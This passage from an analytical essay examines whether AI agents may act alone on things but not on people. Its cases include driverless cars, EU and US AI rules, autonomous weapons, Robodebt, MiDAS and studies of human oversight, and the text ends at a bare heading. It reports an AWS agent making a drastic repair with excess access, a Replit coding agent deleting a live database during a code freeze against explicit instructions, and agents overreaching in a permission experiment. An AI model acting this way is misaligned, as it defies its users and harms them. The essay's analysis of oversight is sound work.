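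The accounts of the December outage are easier to reconcile. Someone gave an agent too much access, and the agent used it for a drastic repair. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but that doesn't make it safe to give an agent such access. The harm was minor because few people will suffer from being unable to view a breakdown of their cloud bill for half a day. It would have been much greater if customers had depended more heavily on the system. According to the Financial Times, a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 took ChatGPT and other companies' apps and websites offline, though the newspaper does not attribute that outage to AI.

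Amazon's response fits poorly with the people-or-things rule. The company made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. This put a human check on changes to its own equipment, whether or not a particular change would affect anyone's rights. A company that took the rule literally would have had no reason to add that check to an environment that looked like its own property.

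### Driverless cars

Some machines that operate near people act too fast for a human to approve each action. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 29 metres every second, so if a remote employee needed two seconds to approve braking, the car would cover 58 metres before it began to slow. Steering, accelerating and changing lanes can also endanger people, so a strict rule reserving such actions for human approval would make driverless cars impossible.

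Banning driverless cars on that ground could lead to more injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its record over more than 270 million miles with that of human drivers in similar conditions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company found 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

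Those are the company's own figures, and Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Today's cars may behave differently from those that drove many of the miles. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favours Waymo. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco.

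A good average can also hide a situation that the cars handle badly. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to drive around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had done the same after similar incidents in May and had begun restoring the service in late July.

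Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so regulators intervened before anyone was hurt. They closed freeways to the cars until the company can show that its vehicles reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but did not require a human to approve each lane change. Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, and it can still test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Remote staff help cars that run into problems, which is why Reimer prefers "highly automated" to "autonomous".

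Other dangerous machines have similar controls. ICRC (2019), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, observes that industry standards for factory robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for predictability and operating limits. They also require either a human supervisor who can intervene or a fail-safe that puts the machine into a safe state when something goes wrong.

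Regulators can decide where a car may drive without knowing whom it will encounter, because it should brake for any pedestrian. A bank director's blanket order to refuse low-scoring applicants is different because it ignores important facts about individual applicants.

### Infrastructure in European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of them, including software that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants. It also lists safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The lawmakers therefore put some systems that act on things in the same category as systems that decide about people.

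Article 14 requires developers to design every high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, and stop it, but in general they don't have to approve each action. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most systems, Article 14 requires less human control than a rule that reserves decisions about people for humans, but more than a rule that lets AI act alone on things.

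The infrastructure category is also narrower than it may sound. A recital describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. Software that detects dangerous overloads on the supplier's network would probably qualify. The agent that balances supply and demand might not, even though its mistakes could leave a whole district without power, because the network can't function without balancing.

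The Act does treat people and things differently in its remedies. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can often demand an explanation, but this right doesn't cover the infrastructure category. Neither does the requirement that certain organisations assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The difference makes some sense, because Ana can use an explanation to challenge a refused loan, while a household in a blackout mainly needs the power back. But the household might also want to know why the agent chose its street.

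These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments adopted in June postponed those for Annex III systems to December 2027. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) gives the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, and describes the aim as helping companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the amendments also took machinery out of the Act's direct application. The European Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, such as factory robots, under the EU's separate machinery regulation.

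American guidance on the government's own use of AI began with two categories that resemble the division between people and things. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, named them "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI in March 2024. The first covered decisions about a particular person or organisation that significantly affected matters such as civil rights, privacy or access to government services. The second included the control of dams, electrical grids and water systems.

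Agencies had to test and monitor both kinds, and to identify which of the AI's actions required additional human oversight. If nobody could intervene quickly enough, the system needed a fail-safe. For rights-impacting AI only, agencies also had to notify people of adverse decisions and offer them a way to appeal. As in the European Act, the distinction mattered more for what an affected person could do afterwards than for whether the system needed oversight.

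In April 2025, under a new president, the office replaced this guidance and merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI. The definition covers significant effects on civil rights and access to credit, housing and employment, as well as on health, safety and critical infrastructure. Like the earlier safety category, it includes "strategic assets", such as high-value government property. An agency's equivalent of the bank's market forecasts could therefore receive protection because of its value, without proof that losing it would affect a person's rights.

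The guidance binds only federal agencies, not private banks or electricity suppliers. But two administrations that disagreed about much of AI policy both put infrastructure under stricter controls, which suggests that the case for doing so doesn't depend on how heavily one thinks AI should be regulated.

### Autonomous weapons

The debate over autonomous weapons contains the most literal attempt to draw a line between people and things. After someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without human intervention. It fires when its sensors detect something that matches a stored target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of ship. Its user does not know exactly what it will strike, or when. Existing examples include systems that shoot down missiles approaching a warship and, in a crude form, landmines.

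The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) has proposed a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapons. The first is weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second is weapons that target people, and ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* defines targeting people as applying force "against persons directly as opposed to against objects". Armed forces could use other autonomous weapons within limits on their targets and on the duration, area and scale of their use. For example, civilians could not be present, and a human would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. ICRC (2026) repeated this proposal in March.

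The prohibition on targeting people resembles the reservation, since a soldier could still decide to shoot at an enemy but could not leave that choice to a machine. The proposal contains nothing like the permission, because even a weapon that strikes only objects would have to stay within all of these limits.

The ICRC has ethical and legal reasons for treating people differently from things. Its ethical argument is that machines have no moral agency, so letting them decide to kill someone fails to recognise that person's dignity. Leaving the decision to a machine also removes the possibility that a soldier will hold fire when shooting would be lawful, which is close to the argument that a human should decide because a human can show mercy.

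The legal argument is that a person can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, by surrendering or being wounded, while the legal status of a warship or a military radar is much more stable. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) points out that a soldier laying down a rifle may look, to a sensor, much like one preparing to fire it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states regard it as surrender and others as a request to negotiate. A person's status can also depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft, but one who steals them for personal gain is not.

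This second argument concerns how long a classification stays accurate, so it can also apply to things. Suppose the supplier tells its network agent to disconnect an empty warehouse first whenever power runs short. If the council later turns the warehouse into an emergency shelter, the instruction becomes dangerous even though the agent and the building's connection haven't changed. Limiting how long an agent may act on an instruction would reduce this danger, much as the ICRC would limit how long a weapon may stay active.

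### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that 128 states have joined. Before its review conference in November 2026, Austria, Brazil and five other states proposed negotiating binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

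The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for experts to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will decide later whether it will be binding. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that a draft from about 2 a.m. still referred to an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but that the phrase was gone by 3:30, after Russia reportedly objected. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. Whatever its cause, the edit matters because the ICRC's proposal consists of prohibitions and restrictions, and the mandate no longer calls for the instrument to include either.

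The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear negotiating mandate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, describes the result in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) as both a significant achievement and a glass half full or half empty. For now, apart from the treaties on mines, no treaty specifically prohibits autonomous weapons from targeting people, though the general laws of war apply to all autonomous weapons.

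### People inside targets, and sites with two uses

The distinction between people and objects is hard to maintain when an object contains people. A tank has a crew, and a large warship can carry hundreds of sailors. An autonomous missile that recognises only the ship's radar signature could kill all of them, yet the ICRC's proposal would restrict that weapon rather than prohibit it. The ICRC believes its ethical concerns apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, though most strongly to those that target people directly, and it quotes a joint report that extends the concerns to inhabited aircraft, vehicles and buildings. The people killed have the same dignity in either case, so dignity cannot justify banning weapons that target people while only restricting the missile. The justification has to rely partly on the warship's more stable legal status.

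Things that both soldiers and civilians use raise a different problem. A power station might supply a military radar and a hospital. A pickup truck might carry fighters in the morning and a farmer's vegetables in the afternoon, and an autonomous weapon could not distinguish the two uses by the truck's shape. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles and military radars. This would rule out ordinary trucks and power stations, even when the laws of war allowed soldiers to attack them with other weapons.

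That solution protects civilians only by separating objects with a predictable military function from objects whose status depends on who is using them. Under the ICRC's distinction, being an object isn't enough to make something a permissible target.

It is also unclear what counts as targeting a person. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British campaign group Article 36, explains that a weapon that targets people would detect them through "proxy indicators", such as contours and gestures. A manufacturer could instead program a weapon to look for motorcycles. The weapon would kill riders just as reliably, but the manufacturer could say that the target was a vehicle.

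### Whether a ban on targeting people could still work

Supporters of a ban can answer that it doesn't have to prevent every death to be worthwhile. The ICRC's main precedent is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which defines them as mines designed to be set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Mines designed for vehicles fall outside the definition, although they kill the people in the vehicles. The treaty still prohibits a weapon that has killed and maimed many civilians, and an inspector can often identify a banned mine by the pressure needed to trigger it.

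Inspectors could examine an autonomous weapon in a similar way. They could look at its target profiles and training data, and test whether it fires at a human-shaped dummy. They could also test how it responds to motorcycles with and without riders. This would be much easier than predicting every way an attack on an object might harm someone.

But software makes the check less reliable than it is for a mine. The ICRC warns that a software upgrade, or even a change in military doctrine, could turn some remote-controlled weapons into autonomous ones. An update could also change a weapon's target profile days after it passed inspection. Inspectors would need access to updates and strike records, which armed forces would be reluctant to provide. States can also abandon an agreement when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty,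 citing the danger from Russia.

A ban would still be easier to introduce before armies come to depend on the weapons. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except mines, and in 2025 it found that armed forces still generally used autonomous weapons only against military objects. According to ABC News, activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in conflict zones in a few instances, but not widely. Most armed forces would therefore have little to give up now.

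This defence of the ban works only if a weapon has a purpose that an inspector can test. The supplier's network agent has no target profile to examine, and the command that protects a transformer from overheating may also cut power to someone's ventilator.

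## Records, scores and settings: when a change to data decides about people

When an electricity supplier's agent opens a switch, an engineer can work out which streets will lose power, but the effects of changing a record are harder to trace. Suppose the imaginary bank's agent changes one word in a personnel file from "active" to "left". This may only bring the file up to date, or it may stop an employee's pay and disable their badge. Data is therefore the hardest case for the people-or-things rule, which counts data among the things an agent may change on its own.

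### A test for records that decide

Some records only describe a person, while others determine that person's status. A useful test is whether a person or system acts on an entry without first checking whether it is true and whether it justifies the next step. An employee who reads the entry and simply carries out the next step has not made that check. If that step affects someone's rights, whoever wrote the entry has in effect made the decision.

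| Record | What happens next | Does anyone look again? | Does the record decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Caller sounded upset" | A complaints officer may read it before phoning back | Yes | No |
| "Prefers email" | The bank emails its newsletter | No | No, because little depends on it |
| Postal address | A letter goes there and starts a deadline for objecting | No | Yes, if the address is wrong |
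| "Owes £600" | Software adds a fee and passes the debt to a collector | No | Yes |
| "Employment ended" | Payroll stops the pay and the door refuses the badge | No | Yes |

Whether changing a record affects people depends on what uses the record, so the answer can change while the record stays the same. Labeling an account "dormant" is harmless until somebody installs a program that closes dormant accounts. Something similar happened in Australia to records about hundreds of thousands of people.

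### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for the Australian government's scheme to recover overpaid benefits, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services had compared benefit claims with tax records since 2004. According to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the country's acting ombudsman, this comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the riskiest. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, wrote to the employer. Guidelines allowed the officer to estimate fortnightly income from an annual figure only after trying "every possible means" of finding the actual amount.

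Under that system, a discrepancy was only a reason to investigate. From July 2015, staff stopped writing to employers and used the estimate whenever someone failed to reply or replied incompletely. From September 2016, software handled most of the process. It sent a letter giving the person 21 days to confirm their income online, then a reminder. If the person did not respond, it spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period of employment, calculated any debt, added a 10% recovery fee and issued a bill. The department planned about 783,000 of these interventions for 2016–17. It could now also pursue discrepancies stored since 2010–11, so old entries could become debts without anyone editing them.

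Averaging gives wrong answers when income is uneven. Suppose a café worker earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses the shifts and correctly claims benefits for the other sixteen. The employer reports that the job lasted all year. The annual total of A$13,000 is right, but spread over 26 fortnights it becomes A$500 in each, so the software counts A$500 as undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the worker gets a bill for 16 × A$250 = A$4,000, plus the fee, despite never having been overpaid. A lawyer quoted in LSJ, an Australian legal journal, also says that an annual figure can't establish what someone earned in a particular past fortnight.

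The comparison with tax records was the same before and after automation. The data operation became a decision about a person later, when the software filled a gap with an estimate and used it to bill the person. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes a royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

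Checking only the data handling could miss the problem. In April 2017 Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it calculated them. But the government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for claiming a debt from averaged income alone. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from tax refunds and bank accounts. The judgment approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation. It also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

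Even a small clerical change could do harm. A student with several casual jobs, whom Glenn calls Ms C, received a bill for A$4,386.09. She asked for a reassessment, but five weeks later a debt collector demanded the full amount. An officer then wrongly changed the status of her case to "completed", which generated a letter telling her she owed nothing. Staff at a government office told her the letter was wrong. When the department reassessed her case manually, the debt fell to A$507.55.

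### MiDAS

Michigan automated accusations of fraud as well as debts. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and let it make fraud findings until August 2015. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, from December 2020, describes the software as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed decision trees:

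1. It flagged a discrepancy between the wages an employer reported and the benefits a person claimed.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire.
3. If no answer arrived within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded that the person had deliberately committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person said the mistake was unintentional.
4. It issued notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
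5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment. Collection could then extend to tax refunds and wages.

The third step turned data about wages into a decision about a person. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. It treated an unanswered form as proof, although people fail to answer forms for many reasons. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account. More than a year later, the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded US$7,095 plus a penalty of US$28,380.

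Staff acted on the finding without rechecking it, so they were unlikely to notice a mistake. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* summarises testimony from several of them. The collections unit had no part in deciding whether a finding was correct, and its head had no power to stop collection. Staff in the bankruptcy unit assembled files for the state's lawyers without reviewing the documents.

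Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the agency sent questionnaires and fraud notices to her old address. It then took almost US$6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. She says she learned of the accusation only in 2017, years after the deadline for an ordinary appeal, so her case shows how much can depend on an address. It is weak evidence that the fraud finding was wrong, because she acknowledged reporting her wages incorrectly and admitted the alleged fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, although she maintained in the lawsuit that she had made an honest mistake.

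The state later reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, or about 34,000. A more widely quoted figure of 93% (Associated Press, 2017) came from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases. In most of the reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so the data correctly showed an overpayment but could not support the software's finding of fraud.

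The agency also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases that the computer had referred to an investigator. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of involving a person. Staff could also apply the same decision trees as the software. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of the reversals in a partial review of these cases came from averaging wages over a whole quarter, much the same error as in Robodebt.

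Michigan agreed to a US$20 million settlement in 2022, and a court approved it in January 2024. About 3,000 people were due to share the money, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The state has since prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

### How a decision disappears into steps

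Most of MiDAS's steps look like data handling when taken separately. It compared two files, sent a form, recorded that no reply had come, changed a status from "pending" to "issued" and copied a balance into a demand for payment. An agent that checked each step against the people-or-things rule might see no obvious need for a human until the state was about to take somebody's tax refund. A person approving that last step would see a valid-looking debt and a deadline that had passed.

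Judges have disagreed about which step deprived people of their property. The district court thought the agency had done so by the time it sent the notices, because it had already ended their right to benefits, demanded repayment and imposed penalties. In June 2023, an appeal court held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that the four remaining claimants lost property only when the state collected the money or denied them new benefits, months or years later. They had therefore received some notice and a chance to appeal beforehand, and the court found two supervisors immune from the claim.

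The appeal court's answer is reasonable for a dispute about property, since the state had not yet taken any money. For a limit on AI agents, the fraud finding is a better place to require a human decision, because everything after it followed automatically unless the accused person objected, and someone who never received the notice could not object.

Dividing a decision can also put the human at the wrong step. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes how Australia now sets support packages for older people. A human assesses the person and enters the results, then a program calculates the package. The human can't override it, so although the assessor influences the outcome, this isn't a human decision in the sense the rule requires.

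Different organisations may also carry out the steps. This was the difficulty in the SCHUFA case, where the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be the decision. The same problem arises inside one company when a ranking leaves most job applications unread.

### Replit and the effect of missing data

Deleting a record can also decide something about a person, since Robodebt and MiDAS could both act on missing information. In July 2025 an AI coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database while the investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an app. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. By the agent's own count, reported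 in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the deletion wiped out records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Replit recovered the data, which consisted of executives' contact details, according to a press interview quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

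Lemkin was clearly affected, because he lost time and, for a while, the database. The agent also destroyed information about the executives, which would count as affecting them if the rule covered every use of personal data. But they were probably no worse off for being deleted from someone else's contact list. The deletion led to no decision about them unless another program relied on the list, for example to control who could log in. The agent had still disobeyed its user, so a good permission system should have stopped it whether or not the deletion affected the executives.

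The same command could be much more dangerous in another database. Suppose the electricity supplier keeps a list of homes with medical equipment, and its disconnection software skips every address on the list. If an agent deletes the list, the software will no longer skip those homes. Restoring a backup the next morning won't help a patient who lost power overnight. The supplier could reduce the danger by having the software stop disconnecting homes when the list is missing.

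Records can also disappear because somebody set them to expire. Robodebt's designers kept people with certain "vulnerability indicators" out of the fully automated process, so losing an indicator could change how the department treated someone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that these indicators never expire automatically. It said staff should contact the person before removing one, and remove it only with confirmation that the vulnerability has ended.

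### One edit and 2,000 blocked payments

Settings affect people without containing any information about them. Suppose the bank handles one million legitimate payments a day, and its fraud software blocks any payment that scores above a certain threshold. An agent lowers the threshold slightly because fraud has been rising. Wrongful blocks increase from 0.5% to 0.7% of legitimate payments, or from 5,000 to 7,000 a day. That one edit blocks 2,000 more legitimate payments a day, or 60,000 in a 30-day month.

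The edit changes one number in a configuration file and names no customer. But the fraud software applies that number to every payment without checking whether it is appropriate, so the setting meets the test for a record that decides. Most of the customers may clear the problem in a minute by replying to a text message, but others may miss a rent payment or be unable to buy a train ticket home.

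The average can also hide which customers are harmed. Suppose customers who regularly send money abroad make 50,000 of the million payments, and all 2,000 extra blocks fall on them. Their rate of wrongful blocks rises from 0.5% to 4.5%, while everyone else's stays the same. The new setting may still be worthwhile if it stops enough fraud, since fraud also harms people, but someone has to weigh the fraud prevented against the extra wrongful blocks.

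Bank staff could not sensibly decide a million payments one by one, but a person could decide on the setting after testing it on last week's payments to estimate how many legitimate ones it would block and whose they were. The bank would also need to give customers a quick way to release a blocked payment, because the person approving the setting does not consider each customer's case.

Small adjustments that the agent makes alone can add up to a large change. If each one raises the rate of wrongful blocks by 0.01 percentage points, 100 more payments are wrongly blocked each day, and 20 adjustments produce the same 2,000. A limit on the size of each adjustment would not prevent this, so the bank should instead limit the total change since a person last approved the setting.

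### Applying the rule to the whole process

Supporters of the people-or-things rule can answer these cases by applying the rule to the whole process instead of to each action. On this view, Michigan's comparison of wages, its questionnaire, its fraud finding and its seizure of tax refunds were parts of a single decision about a claimant, which a human should have made. This improves the rule, because nobody could avoid it by dividing the work among several agents or programs.

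It makes the permission to act alone on data much narrower, though. Almost any record at a bank can eventually contribute to a decision about a customer, and a process can begin with a tax return in one department and end with a private debt collector. Requiring a human at every step would leave the agents little useful work, but if a human at any one step were enough, the rule would achieve almost nothing. For example, an examiner opened Cahoo's case, but the eventual finding rested on Cahoo's failure to answer the questionnaire.

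A workable version would let agents prepare a case but require a human decision before the first entry on which others will act without looking again. In Michigan that was the fraud finding, and in Australia it was the debt. Agents could still compare files and request payslips. The organisation would have to know where that point lies, which requires at least the following records:

- **What uses each field:** a list of the programs, teams and outside companies that act on it, and what they do if it is empty.
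- **Where each value came from:** its source and date, and whether it is a measurement or an estimate. A label reading "averaged" beside the café worker's A$500 would have warned anyone who relied on it.
- **Who or what changed it:** the person or program, the time, and the version of the rules then in force.
- **What the affected person received:** each notice, whether it arrived, and any reply.
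- **Where the value went:** every recipient, so that a correction reaches a debt collector as well as the original file.

MiDAS shows how useful the third kind of record can be. In its log, the word "batch" beside a stage meant that the software had changed the status automatically. A state witness who reviewed Mendyk's file concluded that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the log showed "batch" beside the crucial changes, which were made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An employee's name in the log would have been weaker evidence, because someone can edit a file without considering the case.

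The royal commission recommended that the government get legal advice on its data exchanges from end to end, properly document every step in data matching, and publish business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. These measures would make it easier to find the step that determines the outcome for a person, but they would not put a human at that step.

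A bank could list the ways it can harm a customer, such as refusing a loan, blocking a payment, closing an account or reporting a default, and trace each one back to the records that can cause it. This would be quicker than cataloguing every field in its data, which would take years. The bank could then limit its agents' ability to edit the records it had traced and give them general access to other data.

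The list would need regular updating, particularly if agents write software as well as edit data. Suppose a server agent saves money by writing a nightly script that closes every account labelled "dormant". The agent hasn't changed any customer's record, but customers can now lose their accounts because of a label that an employee added years ago to tidy a mailing list.

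## Whether a human decision protects the person

Suppose the imaginary bank has found every record that determines something about a customer and now requires a loan officer's decision on each one. It then complies with the reservation, the half of the people-or-things rule that concerns people. The rule rests on the assumption that this makes applicants safer, which is far from certain. In several experiments, people passed on a machine's mistakes or added their own.

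### Deciding and signing

The rule requires that the person reviewing a decision be able to change it. A loan officer who reads the applicant's file, forms an opinion and is free to grant the loan meets this requirement. An officer who just clicks "confirm" when the screen shows "refuse" does not, though the bank's log may look the same in both cases.

An officer with enough authority, information and time can still merely sign off on a machine's recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily. The officer may follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence in the file, or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

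Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people seemed unable to do the job the policies gave them. The policies could also do harm by making faulty software look safe and helping agencies and vendors escape blame for it. Green proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of human oversight works.

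Later experiments support Green's first conclusion, although automation bias explains only some of their results. The experiments did not test whether oversight makes faulty software look safe, but Uber relied on its two human reviewers to make its software look safe until the Amsterdam court asked what they had done.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the study and published the full report in 2025. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals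 earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

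Despite the warning, participants followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. Participants without AI tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. Changing the software therefore did more for equal treatment of men and women than having a professional check its advice.

The professionals often rejected the AI's advice, however. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and were more likely to follow the generic AI when its recommendations matched those preferences. A bank that measured only how often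 its officers disagreed with the agent would have mistaken this for effective oversight.

The experiment was artificial, because adding up numbers isn't a normal job and participants saw only six facts about each applicant. But some of what they said in follow-up interviews probably applies to real offices. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

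People followed the advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 online participants screen CVs for 16 occupations. Each time, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants therefore had to favour one group slightly, choosing two candidates from it and one from the other.

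Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants favoured white candidates about half the time. They favoured white candidates about 90% of the time when the simulated AI recommended only white candidates for a high-status job, and about 9% of the time when it recommended only the others. When the researchers reduced the bias to rates they had measured in real language models, participants still reproduced it almost exactly. Many participants followed the recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations. That finding is weak because none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

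The four candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one, and the experiment doesn't show that people would accept a recommendation that the CVs contradicted. Participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, and the researchers discarded the 15% of original trials in which participants chose the unqualified candidate. But racial bias is hardest for a recruiter to notice when candidates are equally good, because each choice looks reasonable by itself.

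Together, the two studies suggest that the bank can't rely on its officers to correct a biased agent, whether they tend to follow its advice or resist it.

### What people approve when an agent asks

People may not protect themselves much better than loan officers and recruiters protect the strangers they judge. In Ting Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

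One group had to approve or refuse every action. A second group saw only the actions an AI model referred to them. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money, and then decided any cases their rules left open.

The third group had the weakest protection. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. In the other two groups, no overreach went ahead without a person's approval. Across the whole experiment, participants approved 371 of the agent's 745 requests to do something outside its task.

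The second group's results are a particular problem for the people-or-things rule. The AI model correctly referred all seven overreach actions to a human, but participants then approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions.

Participants used some judgment in what they approved. Those who decided every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the overreach. Some of the overreach was fairly harmless. Of this group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The money and messages were imaginary, so participants may have been more relaxed than they would be at home. But real users can be relaxed too, as Claude Code's users were when they accepted 93% of its permission prompts.

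All three groups reported a high degree of control, including the one that blocked the least overreach. If the bank asks its officers whether they feel in charge, it therefore won't learn whether they are protecting applicants.

### When reviewers do catch mistakes

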